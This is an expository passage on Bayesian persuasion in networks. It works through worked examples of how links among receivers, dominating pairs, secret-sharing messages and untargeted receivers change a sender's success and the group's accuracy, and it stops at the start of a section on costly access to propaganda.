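The step from pairs to a circle adds five links at once. *Persuading communicating voters* (Kerman and Tenev, 2021), which has the earliest version of the result, adds one link at a time to a group of four receivers, here called Ann, Bob, Carla and Dan. The sender needs to persuade two of them, and the prior is 1/3. When the receivers are isolated, the sender always succeeds, because in the bad state it can persuade two of the four every time.

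1. Link Ann and Bob. The value stays at 1. In the bad state, the sender tosses a fair coin and encourages either Ann and Bob or Carla and Dan.
2. Link Bob and Carla as well. The value drops to 5/6.
3. Link Carla and Dan as well, so that the four form a line. The value returns to 1.

After the second link, Bob sees every message that Ann or Carla sees. To succeed every time, the sender would have to persuade exactly two people on each occasion in the bad state, and each person half the time. Nobody could ever refuse in the good state, so anyone who refused would know that the state is bad. If Ann or Carla knew this, so would Bob. Bob could therefore be persuaded in the bad state only when Ann and Carla were too, which would make three people instead of two. The sender does best by giving up on Bob, always sending him the same message, and trying to persuade two of the other three. The formula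 for isolated receivers then gives a payoff of 1/3 × (3 + 2)/2 = 5/6.

The third link lets Carla see Dan's message, which Bob cannot see, and this makes Bob useful to the sender again. In the bad state, the sender now sends one discouraging message, to Ann or Dan with equal probability. If Ann gets it, she and Bob learn the truth while Carla and Dan adopt. If Dan gets it, he and Carla learn the truth while Ann and Bob adopt. If the third link had joined Bob to Dan instead, Bob would have seen every message and the value would have stayed at 5/6.

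### Messages without a fixed meaning

A fourth link, between Dan and Ann, closes the line into a circle. The experiment for the line no longer works, because any discouraging message now reaches three of the four people. Kerman and Tenev found an experiment that keeps the value at 1, in which no single message is good or bad news. Suppose the sender hands out red and blue cards, and each person sees her own card and those of her two neighbours. In the good state, two adjacent people get red cards and the other two get blue ones, so each person's two neighbours always hold different colours. In the bad state, the sender deals either one or three red cards, choosing at random among the eight ways to do so. Because the number of red cards is then odd, one of the opposite pairs (Ann and Carla, or Bob and Dan) holds matching cards and the other does not.

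If Ann's and Carla's cards match, Bob and Dan, who sit between them, know that the state is bad and don't adopt. Ann and Carla see two different colours on Bob's and Dan's cards, so they adopt. In the bad state, exactly two people always adopt, and each person sees different colours on her neighbours' cards half the time, so seeing them leaves her posterior at 1/2.

Varying the messages in the good state can also help the sender when simpler experiments are available. Take six people in a line, with a critical mass of four and a prior of 1/3, and suppose the sender always sends the encouraging message in the good state. A discouraging message to any of the four people in the middle would reach three people and leave only three who might adopt, so the sender can discourage only one of the two people at the ends. The third and fourth people then adopt whenever the sender succeeds. Since the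 sender can persuade them at most half the time in the bad state, it gets no more than the public value of 2/3.

Kerman and Tenev's better experiment again uses two colours, and in the good state it gives everybody red or everybody blue, with equal odds. In the bad state the sender mixes the colours in one of four ways, each with probability 1/4:

- The first three people get red and the last three blue, so only the third and fourth people see both colours.
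- The first person gets blue and everybody else red, so only the first and second see both.
- The last person gets red and everybody else blue, so only the fifth and sixth see both.
- The colours alternate, so everybody sees both.

Anyone who sees two colours knows the state is bad, and anyone who sees one colour has a posterior of 1/2 and acts. When the state is bad, exactly four people act in three cases out of four, so the sender succeeds with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 = 5/6, the same value as for six isolated receivers.

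When receivers are isolated, the sender needs to consider only experiments whose messages are recommendations, and the best experiment always recommends acting when the state is good. Neither simplification holds for networks in general, so Kerman and colleagues find the best experiment only for particular families of networks. For some other families, they know the sender's highest possible payoff but don't have an explicit experiment that achieves it.

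### Why the number of links says so little

A single link between receivers can eliminate the sender's gain from private messages. In Kerman and Tenev's 2022 example, a chief executive wants a three-member board to approve a new hire. Approval takes two votes, and the prior probability that the candidate is good is 1/3. If the members do not share their messages, the board approves the hire with probability 5/6. If two of them do, they vote alike, so any majority must include both. The probability then falls to 2/3, the same as with a public message.

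In a larger group, several links can leave the sender's payoff unchanged. Suppose that four of nine board members share everything with each other, which takes six links, while the other five share nothing. Five votes are needed. The four act as a block, so in the bad state the chief executive encourages the five separate members with probability 0.4, the block and one random separate member with probability 0.5, and nobody with probability 0.1. The block is then encouraged with probability 0.5, and so is each separate member, since 0.4 + 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.5. Exactly five people vote yes in each of the first two cases, and the value is 14/15, the same as with no links. The four pairs had fewer links but a lower value. Kerman and Tenev prove that links among the other receivers never affect the sender's payoff if at least k receivers have no links and k is at least half of n.

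Suppose that the nine form three groups of four, three and two, with full sharing inside each group. Any two groups together have at least five members, but no single group does. The sender therefore faces the same problem as persuading two out of three people, and the value is 5/6. The groups contain ten links in total. Kerman and Tenev show that adding up to eleven links between groups need not lower the value, as long as each group keeps one member with no links outside it. The sender gives informative messages only to those three members and sends everybody else the same message regardless of the state. Each group learns the informative message from its own member, and the links between groups carry no information.

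With this device, a very dense network need not hurt the sender. Take 121 people in eleven groups of eleven, with a critical mass of 66. If each group keeps one member with no outside links, the other ten in each group can all link to each other across groups. The network then has 6,105 of the 7,260 possible links, but the sender still does as well as with 121 isolated receivers, succeeding with probability 17/18 when the prior is 1/3. *Bayesian Persuasion in Networks* develops experiments of this kind. They never target certain receivers, which in effect divides the network. They give lower bounds on what the sender can achieve and conditions under which it reaches the best possible value.

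These results depend on how far messages travel. If the 121 people passed on everything they heard, every message would reach everybody and the value would drop to 2/3. But messages can travel more than one step without lowering the value. Suppose they travel two steps in each direction on the circle of nine. Each customer then sees five messages, as in a network with 18 links where messages travel only one step. No customer sees everything that another sees, so by the theorem of Babichenko and colleagues the value is still 14/15. The same holds at three steps, where each customer sees seven messages, the equivalent of 27 links. At four steps everybody sees all nine, and the value falls to 2/3.

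## Who sees everything that someone else sees

On the circle of nine, the company loses nothing even though every customer sees three messages, whereas a single link on a board of three can eliminate the sender's whole gain from private messages. The difference is that on the board one receiver sees everything that another sees. Ann *information-dominates* Bob if she sees every message that he sees. If they see exactly the same messages, each dominates the other.

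When people see only their own messages and those of their neighbours, Ann can dominate Bob, meaning that she sees everything he sees, only if they are linked. Otherwise she misses the message addressed to him. So nobody dominates anybody if, in every linked pair, each person has a neighbour outside the pair who is not linked to the other. This holds in a circle of more than three people. In a linked pair with no other links, each member dominates the other, and in the complete network everybody dominates everybody.

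### How dominating pairs rank networks

Babichenko and colleagues compare two networks with the same receivers. They prove that the sender does at least as well in the first network as in the second, for every prior and all payoffs, if and only if every dominating pair in the first is also a dominating pair in the second. A network with no dominating pairs meets this condition even when compared with the empty network, so it does not lower the sender's payoff.

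The theorem also covers receivers who care about each other's actions. It assumes that receivers with the same beliefs behave the same way, whatever messages gave them those beliefs. Galperti and Perego had already proved a similar result for path-wide sharing, ranking networks by how connected they are. Babichenko and colleagues reached theirs independently.

A network can be very dense without any dominating pair. One example is the complete network of nine customers with six of its 36 links removed. Three of the removed links connected separate pairs of customers, and the other three connected the remaining three customers to each other. Everybody still sees at least seven of the nine messages, but for any two customers, each sees a message that the other misses. With a prior of 1/3 and a critical mass of five, removing the six links raises the value from 2/3 to 14/15, the same as for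 isolated customers.

An example shows one half of the theorem. Suppose Ann dominates Bob in one network but not in another. The two states are equally likely, and the sender gains only if Bob is certain that the state is bad while Ann thinks the good state is at least as likely as the bad one. The sender cannot achieve this in the first network, because Ann sees everything Bob sees. In the second, Bob sees some message that Ann does not, so the sender can use that message to tell him the state and reveal nothing through the others. The sender then succeeds whenever the state is bad, which is half the time. So whenever one receiver dominates another, there is some goal that the sender cannot achieve because of it.

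More surprisingly, dominating pairs are the only restriction that sharing imposes. To prove this, Babichenko and colleagues had to show how a sender can communicate with one person through messages that others also see.

### One recommendation split over two channels

The tool is secret sharing, the coin trick Galperti and Perego use to send Carla a message in two halves. Suppose the company can reach its nine customers only through five newsletters, and each customer reads a different one of the ten possible pairs. Ann reads newsletters 1 and 2. The company wants to tell her either "adopt" or "refuse" without anyone else learning which.

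The sender tosses a fair coin and prints the result in newsletter 1. In newsletter 2 it prints the same face if it recommends adopting and the opposite face if it recommends refusing. Ann reads both newsletters and learns her recommendation by comparing them. Every other customer reads at most one of them. A single newsletter reveals nothing about the recommendation, because it shows heads half the time whatever the recommendation is.

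The company does the same for all nine customers, with a separate coin for each. Ann also sees single halves of other people's recommendations, but to her they are unrelated coin tosses. She learns exactly what a private letter would have told her. The company can therefore run the experiment it designed for isolated customers, and succeeds with probability 14/15.

The circle works the same way. Customer 5 is the only one who sees the messages of both customer 4 and customer 6, so the company puts half of her recommendation in each. Each customer's message then consists of two coin results, one meant for each neighbour.

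On a circle of four, splitting Ann's recommendation into two halves is not enough, because Carla, on the far side, also sees the messages of both Ann's neighbours, Bob and Dan. The company has to split the recommendation into three pieces and put one in each of Ann's, Bob's and Dan's messages. Two of the pieces are coin tosses, and the company picks the third so that an even number of heads means "adopt" and an odd number means "refuse". Carla doesn't see Ann's message, Bob doesn't see Dan's, and Dan doesn't see Bob's, so each of them lacks one piece and learns nothing about the recommendation from the other two.

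In general, for each person who might overhear, the company adds a random piece and puts it in a message that the intended receiver sees but that person does not. Such a message exists as long as nobody dominates the intended receiver. Messages richer than "adopt" or "refuse" need random numbers instead of coins. The proof turns each message into a number between 0 and 1, adds random numbers to it, and keeps only the part after the decimal point.

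If some receivers dominate others, the proof builds the experiment one receiver at a time. It sets aside a receiver whom nobody dominates and arranges the messages to everyone else so that she learns from them only what those she dominates know. The sender then tells her the rest privately, so she can know more than the people she dominates but never less.

The construction uses many different messages, and every receiver has to know how to decode them. Kerman and colleagues point out that their own experiment for circles needs only two kinds of message and no cryptography. In that experiment, the company discourages a few adjacent people. Their approach also works on some networks that contain dominating pairs. But the theorem gives the value of many networks for which nobody has worked out a simple experiment.

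### How many channels a sender needs

As in the newsletter example, a sender can speak privately to many people through a few channels. This requires that no receiver sees every channel that another sees. Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that the largest collection of channel sets meeting this condition consists of all the sets that include half of the channels, rounded down if the number is odd. Four channels give six such sets, too few for nine customers, and five give ten. A thousand receivers need 13 channels and a million need 23. With fewer, some receiver dominates another, and for some aims the sender does worse than with private persuasion.

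The best experiment can still be hard to compute. Babichenko and colleagues found a fast method for cases in which domination is structured like an organisation chart, where each person has at most one immediate superior. The method also requires a fixed number of states and a sender's payoff that is the sum of separate payoffs from each receiver. It restricts posteriors to a fine grid and solves a linear program, in which each receiver's posteriors must average to the prior and a superior's must be at least as spread out as those of her subordinates. The result can be made as close to the optimum as desired, and the running time grows only moderately with the number of receivers and the precision. The method does not cover a sender who needs a critical mass of adopters, because the value of one adopter then depends on how many others adopt.

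Outside such cases, finding the best experiment can be intractable. Babichenko and colleagues consider a sender who divides the receivers into groups and collects a reward for each group that reaches its own critical mass. The best public and best private experiments are both quick to compute, but with arbitrary channels no fast method exists unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

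The proof reduces the *minimum b-union problem*, which is NP-hard, to a persuasion problem. A sender faces many clients, each on their own channel, and many eavesdroppers, each listening to several channels. The sender gains a lot if at least b clients learn for certain that the state is good, and loses a little for each eavesdropper who learns this too. The best experiment informs a set of exactly b clients with the fewest eavesdroppers in total, and finding that set is the minimum b-union problem. The proof relies on many groups with separate targets, so it does not show how hard the problem is for a single critical mass.

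### A hub that the sender should ignore

The ranking implies that added links cannot help the sender unless they break at least one dominating pair, by giving the dominated person a neighbour whom the dominating person lacks. In the group of four, Bob saw everything that Carla saw until she was linked to Dan.

The rule matters most for people who see many others' messages. In a *star*, one person, the hub, is linked to everyone else, and the others are not linked to each other. Suppose the nine customers form a star, with a critical mass of five and a prior of 1/3. The hub dominates the other eight, and Kerman and colleagues prove that the company loses nothing by always sending her the same message.

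Whenever the hub adopts, the company could tell the other eight what she knows, and they would adopt too. That gives nine adopters when only five are needed, so her choice never decides the outcome, and the company has to find its five adopters among the other eight. In the bad state it can persuade each of them at most half the time, or four people on average, so it succeeds there with probability at most 4/5. The value is 1/3 + 2/3 × 4/5 = 13/15, the same as it would be without the hub.

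The company loses one usable receiver for each hub that is linked to everybody. Among nine customers, two hubs reduce the value to 12/15, three to 11/15 and four to 10/15, which is the public value of 2/3. The network with four hubs has only 26 links, whereas in the 30-link network described above the value is still 14/15, because the links are spread so evenly that nobody is a hub.

An influencer is a different sort of hub because her followers see her messages but she sees none of theirs, so each follower dominates her. Kerman and colleagues note that the company still gets less than the isolated value, for a similar reason.

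### Repairing a hierarchy

Kerman and colleagues show that an experiment can match the isolated value only if it succeeds every time in the good state and persuades either exactly k people or nobody in the bad state. Those it persuades have a posterior of exactly 1/2, and everybody else knows that the state is bad. It must also be able to persuade all receivers equally often in the bad state, since the sender needs to persuade each of them as often as possible.

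This rules out the isolated value in any network that contains a group of more than k people, with no links to anyone outside it, in which one person is linked to all the others and so sees every message they see. In the bad state, at least one member of the group always knows the truth, so the person at the centre knows it too. The sender therefore never persuades her in that state, but to reach the isolated value it would have to persuade her as often as the others.

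Kerman and colleagues' theorem on *stellar* networks concerns hierarchies in which the person at the top is linked to everyone else, and so sees everything they see. The others fall into at least two groups with no links between them, and each group is either a single person or a smaller hierarchy of the same kind. The *depth* is the number of layers below the top. Suppose such a hierarchy forms a separate part of the network, has more than k members, and has at least as many people outside it as its depth. The value is then below the isolated value, and adding the right links raises it to the isolated value.

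For example, six people work in an office. The director is linked to all five others, a team leader is also linked to two assistants, and two advisers are linked only to the director. Two more people work elsewhere. The sender needs five of the eight, and the prior is 1/3. Five links are then added. The leader and advisers, who form the first layer below the director, are linked to one outsider, and the assistants, who form the second layer, are linked to the other. The leader no longer sees everything that the assistants see, and the director sees neither outsider. Now nobody sees everything that someone else sees, so the value becomes 1/3 × 13/5 = 13/15, the most that a sender can get from eight people in any network.

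The same repair works in two related structures. In the first, which Kerman and colleagues call a halo, the people around the hub form a circle, and one outsider is enough. In the second, several people at the top each see everybody in the group. The theorem then requires the number of outsiders to exceed both the number of people at the top and the number of layers.

Kerman and colleagues compare these added links to the liaison roles that firms create after a merger and to suggested contacts on social media. The comparison is only an illustration, since they have no data on whether persuasion became easier in either setting.

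### Eight people and one new link

The sender does not have to break every dominating pair. Kerman and colleagues give an example with eight receivers, a critical mass of four and a prior of 1/3. Receiver 4 is linked to receivers 1, 2, 3 and 5. In a separate group, receiver 6 is linked to receivers 7 and 8.

Since the hub's star has five members, more than the critical mass, the sender can ignore the hub and treat the problem as one with seven receivers. The value is therefore at most 1/3 × 11/4 = 11/12. The sender can reach this bound by encouraging everybody in the good state and mixing three plans in the bad state. With probability 1/2, the sender encourages the group of three and one random person out of 1, 2, 3 and 5. With probability 3/8, the sender encourages all four of those and discourages the group of three. With probability 1/8, the sender discourages everybody but the hub, who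 always gets the same message. In the bad state, each of the seven gets the encouraging message half the time, and the sender succeeds with probability 7/8.

Now add a link between 5 and 6. In the good state the sender still encourages everybody. In the bad state it tosses a coin:

- On heads it discourages only number 6. Numbers 5, 6, 7 and 8 see that message and refuse, while 1, 2, 3 and 4 adopt.
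- On tails it discourages 1, 2 and 3. They refuse, and so does the hub, who sees their messages. Numbers 5, 6, 7 and 8 see nothing discouraging and adopt.

In the bad state, each person sees only encouraging messages half the time, which leaves a posterior of 1/2. Exactly four people adopt every time, so adding one link raises the value from 11/12 to 1. The link works because number 5 now also sees number 6's message, which the hub does not see, so the hub no longer dominates her.

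The hub still dominates 1, 2 and 3, and number 6 dominates 7 and 8. These pairs do no harm because the sender wants their members to act alike anyway. The sender has split the network into two halves of four, each just large enough. Having no dominating pairs is sufficient but not necessary for the isolated value. It guarantees that value for every aim the sender might have, but here the sender has only one.

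### Joining separate groups

Separate groups can also limit the sender. Kerman and colleagues call a network a *galaxy* if it consists of separate groups, each with at least one local hub who is linked to everyone else in the group. Other members may or may not be linked to each other. To match the isolated value, the sender would need every member of a group to learn the truth equally often in the bad state. The local hub learns it whenever any member does, so they would all have to learn it together. Each group would then act as a block, and the sender could get exactly k adopters only by combining whole groups.

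The theorem's main condition is that no combination of groups has exactly k members. Each group must also have at least three members, fewer than k, and no more than half of all receivers. Under these conditions, the value is lower than when receivers are isolated, and adding some set of links restores it. The size conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Four pairs and a single receiver do not meet them, yet joining those nine into a circle raises the value from 8/9 to 14/15.

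Equal groups with full sharing inside each can be linked by numbering the members of every group and joining people with the same number in a ring. With three groups of three, a critical mass of five and a prior of 1/3, each group acts as a block before the rings are added, any two blocks reach the critical mass, and the value is 5/6. With the rings, each person sees five messages instead of three. Two members of the same group see different people outside it, and two people from different groups each see somebody in their own group whom the other cannot see. Nobody therefore sees everything that someone else sees, and the nine new links raise the value to 14/15.

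Kerman and colleagues state this result for any critical mass that is more than half the receivers, less than all of them, and not a multiple of the group size. The last condition is needed because, if the company needs six of the nine customers, it can persuade exactly two whole groups in the bad state three-quarters of the time. Its value is then 1/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 = 5/6, which is already the isolated value for a critical mass of six, and no link can improve on it.

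### Where no added link helps

New links cannot help the sender when a network already has the isolated value. Kerman and colleagues also describe two networks with a lower value that no new link can raise.

One is a network in which one or more hubs are linked to everybody and there are no other links. The star of nine is the simplest case. New links can only connect people who are not hubs, and the hubs already see all of those people's messages, so every dominating pair remains. The repair in the hierarchy and in the eight-person example depended on an outsider whom the hub could not see, and this network has no such outsider.

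The other network has 2k − 2 people who share everything and one person with no links. With a critical mass of k = 5, eight customers form a block and a ninth is alone. The block is large enough to decide the outcome, so the company can do no better than send a public message, and the value is 2/3. The only possible new links join the ninth customer to members of the block, which divides the block into those who see her message and those who don't.

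If either part has five or more members, they act alike and decide the outcome, so the value stays at 2/3. Otherwise each part has four members. The four with the new link see all nine messages, so they act as a hub that the company can ignore. The company then needs both the other four and the ninth customer. Each of these adopts in the bad state at most half the time, so the value is again 2/3.

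The new links break dominating pairs. Before they were added, every member of the block dominated every other, but afterwards the four without a new link did not dominate the four with one. Breaking a dominating pair is therefore necessary for a gain but not sufficient. Kerman and colleagues leave open whether there is a simple general condition under which no added link helps.

The table compares networks of nine customers with a critical mass of five and a prior of 1/3.

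| Network | Links | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One hub | 8 | 13/15 ≈ 0.87 |
| Three groups of three | 9 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
| Two hubs | 15 | 12/15 = 0.80 |
| Three groups of three joined by rings | 18 | 14/15 ≈ 0.93 |
| Three hubs | 21 | 11/15 ≈ 0.73 |
| Four hubs | 26 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| Block of eight and a single customer | 28 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| Complete network without six links | 30 | 14/15 ≈ 0.93 |

### Leaving some receivers untargeted

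The sender ignores the hub of a star by always sending her the same message. Kerman, Tenev and Tsodikovich generalise this method in *Bayesian Persuasion in Networks*. A person who always gets the same message has nothing to pass on, so she separates her neighbours from one another.

An earlier example by Kerman and Tenev applies the method to nine people in a line, with a critical mass of six and a prior of 1/3. The sender gives informative messages only to the second, fifth and eighth. Everyone sees exactly one of these messages, so the line splits into three blocks of three. In the bad state, the sender discourages one of the three recipients at random with probability 3/4, which leaves six adopters, and discourages all three with probability 1/4. Each block therefore learns the truth half the time in that state. The sender succeeds with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 = 5/6, the isolated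 value.

It does so even though the second person dominates the first and the eighth dominates the ninth. Adding all 13 missing links among the six untargeted people also leaves the value unchanged, because nothing informative travels along them.

The same choice of targets can be suboptimal when the critical mass is different. If the nine receivers are connected in a circle and the sender needs only five of them, the three blocks of three give it a value of 5/6, while the most it can achieve is 14/15. To do better than 5/6, it has to send informative messages to more people.

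### What the sender has to know

Most of these results assume that the sender knows every link. Secret sharing depends on this knowledge, because for each possible eavesdropper the sender must find a message that the eavesdropper does not see. Suppose the company splits its recommendations over the circle of nine as described above, unaware that customers 4 and 7 are also friends. Customer 7 then sees both halves of customer 5's recommendation, and customer 4 sees both halves of customer 6's. If 5's recommendation is to refuse, customer 7 now refuses too, which leaves the company with fewer adopters than it needs.

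Of the 126 ways to pick five customers to encourage in the bad state, only 66 still produce five adopters. The company's overall probability of success falls from 14/15 to about 0.65, slightly below the 2/3 it could get with a public message. The simpler experiment, which discourages two adjacent customers, now works for five of the nine adjacent pairs and succeeds with probability 2/3 overall, the same as a public message. In both experiments, one unnoticed friendship removes the whole advantage of private messages.

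Experiments that leave people untargeted are more robust because the sender doesn't need to know the links among those people. Kerman and Tenev give the example of a party that holds rallies in separate regions of a city. Some voters in different regions may talk to each other without the party's knowledge, but the party does no worse as long as the informative messages stay within their own regions.

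Liporace studies a sender who knows only how many links people have, and so cannot target particular positions in the network. When all receivers start from the same prior, the sender's strategies that exploit the network do worse than a public message.

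## Whether sharing brings out the truth when receivers reason correctly

People often expect that a group whose members compare notes will be harder to mislead. The argument behind this expectation has three steps:

1. Sharing gives each person more information.
2. People with more information make fewer mistakes.
3. A group whose members make fewer mistakes makes better decisions.

For the nine software customers, "bringing out the truth" can mean at least three things. A single customer may act correctly, adopting good software and refusing bad software. The group may reach the *correct outcome*, where at least five customers adopt good software or fewer than five adopt bad software. Or the nine messages together may be enough to show whether the software is good, even if nobody sees them all.

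A group's messages can together identify the state even though the group often reaches the wrong outcome. Under the company's best experiment for isolated customers, at least one of the nine messages is discouraging whenever the software is bad, and none is when it is good, so together they always identify the state. Yet the group reaches the correct outcome only two times in five.

### If the company keeps its experiment

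Suppose the customers start sharing and the company keeps using the experiment it designed for isolated customers. If all nine share everything, they see at least four discouraging messages whenever the software is bad and none when it is good. Every customer is then always right, and so is the group.

Partial sharing helps too. If eight of the customers form four pairs, a paired customer adopts bad software only when both she and her friend get the encouraging message, which happens with probability 0.9 × 35/126 = 1/4. She is right with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 = 5/6, up from 2/3. On the circle, a customer adopts bad software only after seeing three encouraging messages. The company sends only five, so at most three customers adopt bad software, too few for the group to adopt it.

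Extra messages from a fixed experiment cannot harm a person who uses Bayes' rule. This follows from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that one experiment is a noisy version of a second exactly when every Bayesian does at least as well with the second, whatever her prior and whatever she has to decide. A customer's own message is a noisy version of everything she and her friends receive, since she can recover it by discarding the rest.

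The theorem covers only people who update correctly. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) points out that mistaken beliefs can lead to errors so harmful that a person would have been better off without the information. The paper also shows that a person must be a Bayesian if she always prefers more information and strictly more information is always useful to her in some decision. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) similarly explains that a rule that does not pick the best action at every belief may do worse with better data, because the data can move people towards the beliefs at which the rule goes wrong.

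### If the company designs a new one

The company knows who shares with whom and changes its experiment to suit. On the complete network its best choice is a public message, and the group is then right two-thirds of the time. That is better than the two-fifths under isolation, but far from the certainty the old experiment would have given.

When customers share, the company releases less information, which offsets part of their gain. A customer on the complete network sees nine messages, but eight of them are copies. Together, the nine messages now identify the state only when they are discouraging, which happens one time in three.

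The messages on the circle are not copies, but the customers there still learn no more from them. In the best experiments for the empty network, the four pairs, the circle and the complete network, each customer ends up with a posterior of 1/2 with probability 2/3 and a posterior of 0 with probability 1/3. By Blackwell's standard she therefore has the same information on all four networks, whether she sees one message, two, three or nine. Sharing gives each person more information when the experiment is fixed, but here the company adjusts the messages so that the extra ones add no information.

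### Equally accurate customers, different groups

Kerman and colleagues publish the company's best experiments and its probability of success but not the customers' accuracy, which can be calculated from the experiments. On all four networks, each customer adopts good software every time and bad software half the time, so she is right with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

The group is right when the software is good, and also when it is bad and the company fails:

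- Empty network: 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/10 = 2/5.
- Four pairs and a single customer: 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 4/9.
- Circle: 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/10 = 2/5.
- Complete network: 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

The table sets these figures beside those for a company that never changes the experiment it designed for isolated customers.

| Network | Each customer right, old experiment | Group right, old experiment | Each customer right, new experiment | Group right, new experiment |
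|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2/3 | 2/5 | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| Four pairs and a single | 5/6 in a pair, 2/3 alone | 34/35 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| Circle | 13/14 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The customers are equally accurate on all four networks once the company redesigns, so the differences between the groups must come from how the customers' errors overlap. Each customer is wrong one time in three, so on average three of the nine are wrong. A wrong group outcome takes at least five errors. On the empty network and the circle, exactly five customers err whenever any do, so the group is wrong with probability 3/5. With four pairs, sometimes six err, and the probability drops to 5/9. On the complete network, all nine err together, so the probability is only 1/3. Sharing helps this group by making its members err together, so the group is wrong less often.

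None of the four groups does better than it would by ignoring the company. Customers who never adopted would be right two times in three, because the software is bad that often.

Having one perfectly informed member does not prevent a group from reaching the wrong outcome either. When the nine customers form a star, the hub sees everybody's messages and is always right, so the company does not try to persuade the hub. The other eight are each still right two times in three, and the group reaches the correct outcome with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/5 = 7/15.

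### When better-informed voters make a worse electorate

Condorcet's *jury theorem* (1785) states that if each voter is right somewhat more than half the time, and their errors are independent, a majority of a large electorate is almost certainly right. *Social Media and Democracy* (Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman, 2022) shows that a sender can make this result fail even when voters share no information.

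In one example, voters choose between alternatives A and B, and each has independent information that is right 55 percent of the time. A social media platform that wants A to win sends each voter one private message. If A is better, the message always favours A. If B is better, it favours A with probability 70 percent, independently for each voter. A voter whose own information favoured B, and who then gets a message for A, believes there is a 54 percent chance that A is better, so she votes for A, as does everyone else who gets a message for A.

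If B is better, each voter is right 30 percent of the time, and the majority of a large electorate is almost never right. If the two alternatives are equally likely to be better, the platform's messages raise a single voter's accuracy from 55 to 65 percent but lower a large electorate's from nearly 100 percent to about 50. Each voter makes fewer mistakes than before, but the mistakes now all occur when B is better, often enough to make the majority wrong.

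Gradwohl and colleagues calculate that if the voters' own information is right more than about 71 percent of the time, no scheme of independent messages lets the platform decide the election. Sharing would also prevent this. If thousands of these voters pooled their own information, they would almost certainly identify the better alternative, whatever the platform sent. The software customers can't do the same, because everything they know about the product comes from the company.

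### How a denser network can do worse

Kerman and colleagues note in a remark on their main theorem that whenever the sender gains from the added links, the outcome is more likely to differ from the true state. The sender always succeeds in the good state on these networks, so the group is right with probability 1 + p − V, where p is the prior probability of the good state and V is the network's value to the sender. Joining the four pairs into a circle lowers this probability from 4/9 to 2/5.

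So a denser network can bring out the truth less often than a sparser one. Elsewhere the same paper more loosely describes receivers as less likely to uncover the truth "when they share information with one another". If this is read as a comparison with receivers who share nothing, it is false in the paper's model, where the sender does at least as well with the empty network as with any other.

For the nine customers, counting errors proves a stronger result. A customer who uses Bayes' rule is wrong at most one time in three, since she could get that by always refusing. The nine therefore make at most three errors on average. Any wrong outcome involves at least five of them, because if the group fails to adopt good software, at least five customers have refused it. The group is then wrong with probability at most 3/5 on any network and under any experiment, and isolated customers already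 face that worst case. (When the critical mass is more than a bare majority, fewer errors are enough to block good software. The argument then also needs the sender to succeed every time in the good state, as it does in the cases that the remark covers.)

Whether receivers lose from the denser network depends on what they care about. Kerman and colleagues' customers care only about their own choice, and each is right two times in three both in the pairs and on the circle, so they lose nothing. In the 2022 version, by Kerman and Tenev, the receivers are voters who care about the result of the vote, so each shares the group's loss. That loss remains even if the sender has to aim for six votes to make sincere voting an equilibrium, since the group's accuracy is then 1/2 without sharing, 5/9 in pairs and 1/2 on the circle.

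A new link can also make a receiver's own choices less accurate. In the example of eight people, this happens to the hub when receiver 5, whom Kerman and colleagues describe as a well-intentioned person who wants to build a bridge, forms a link with the other group. Before the link, the hub adopts the software 3/8 of the time when it is bad, and she is right with probability 3/4 overall. After it, she adopts bad software half the time and is right with probability 2/3, although her own links have not changed. The other seven, including receiver 5, are right with probability 2/3 before and after. The group's accuracy falls from 5/12 to 1/3, and it is now right only when the software is good.

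These results depend on messages travelling only one step. Galperti and Perego proved that if messages travel to the end of every path, extra links can never help a sender who reaches everybody. Joining the pairs would then raise the group's accuracy from 4/9 to 2/3 instead of lowering it.

### Why isolation is the worst case

The claim that no network does worse than isolation depends on two others, each with its own assumptions. It requires that the nine customers' accuracy as a group cannot fall below 2/5, and that isolated customers are already at 2/5.

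The floor of 2/5 depends on customers sharing a correct prior and using Bayes' rule, because only these conditions together guarantee that each customer is wrong at most one time in three. If the software is good one time in three but a customer starts out 90 percent sure that it is good, she adopts it without any encouragement and is wrong two times in three. Liporace studies receivers whose priors differ so much that they would act differently without further news. A customer who misinterprets what her friends tell her can also be wrong more often than one who hears nothing.

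Isolated customers end up at the floor because the company wants exactly five adopters and gains nothing from a sixth. If it earned a fixed sum per adopter instead, it would not care whether it persuaded many customers at once or a few at a time. It might then send isolated customers a public message. That would leave the group right more often than the company's experiment for the circle does, so the theory would no longer determine which network is better for the group.

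The company also needs to be the only source of information. Kerman and Tenev assume that receivers have no private information about the state. If isolated customers had hints of their own, the company could not arrange for exactly five of them to be wrong together, because it would not know who had which hint. The group might then be right more than 2/5 of the time, and links that changed how the hints spread could make it more or less accurate.

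Finally, customers must be able to get their messages without spending time or money. The experiment that is best for the company doesn't make isolated customers' decisions any more accurate, so none of them would spend even a little to see her message. If the company's report took an hour to read, nobody would read it unless the company made it more accurate. Egorov and Sonin build their model around this trade-off, and they also let a receiver leave the reading to her friends.

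## When direct access to the sender's signal is costly

In the model that Egorov and Sonin circulated in 2019 and 2020, each person either pays to get the sender's report directly or hopes to hear it from neighbours. Each link works independently with probability p (which stood for the prior in the earlier formulas). *Authoritarian Propaganda and Social Networks* (Sonin, 2025) replaces that paper, which Sonin calls defunct, and keeps some of its results in an appendix. Its sender is an authoritarian ruler, and its receivers are citizens who want to support the ruler in only one of the two states, for instance when a security threat is real.

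The ruler first commits to a slant. Each citizen then decides whether to *subscribe*, which may require payment or only the time to read the news. The report goes to subscribers and spreads from them along any chain of working links. Everyone gets the same report, so hearing it twice adds no information.

The ruler wants as many supporters as possible and doesn't need to reach a critical mass. If the report were free, the network would make no difference to the ruler, because the ruler could send everyone the most slanted report they would still follow. Links matter here only because they change who is willing to pay for the report.

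### How the price limits the slant

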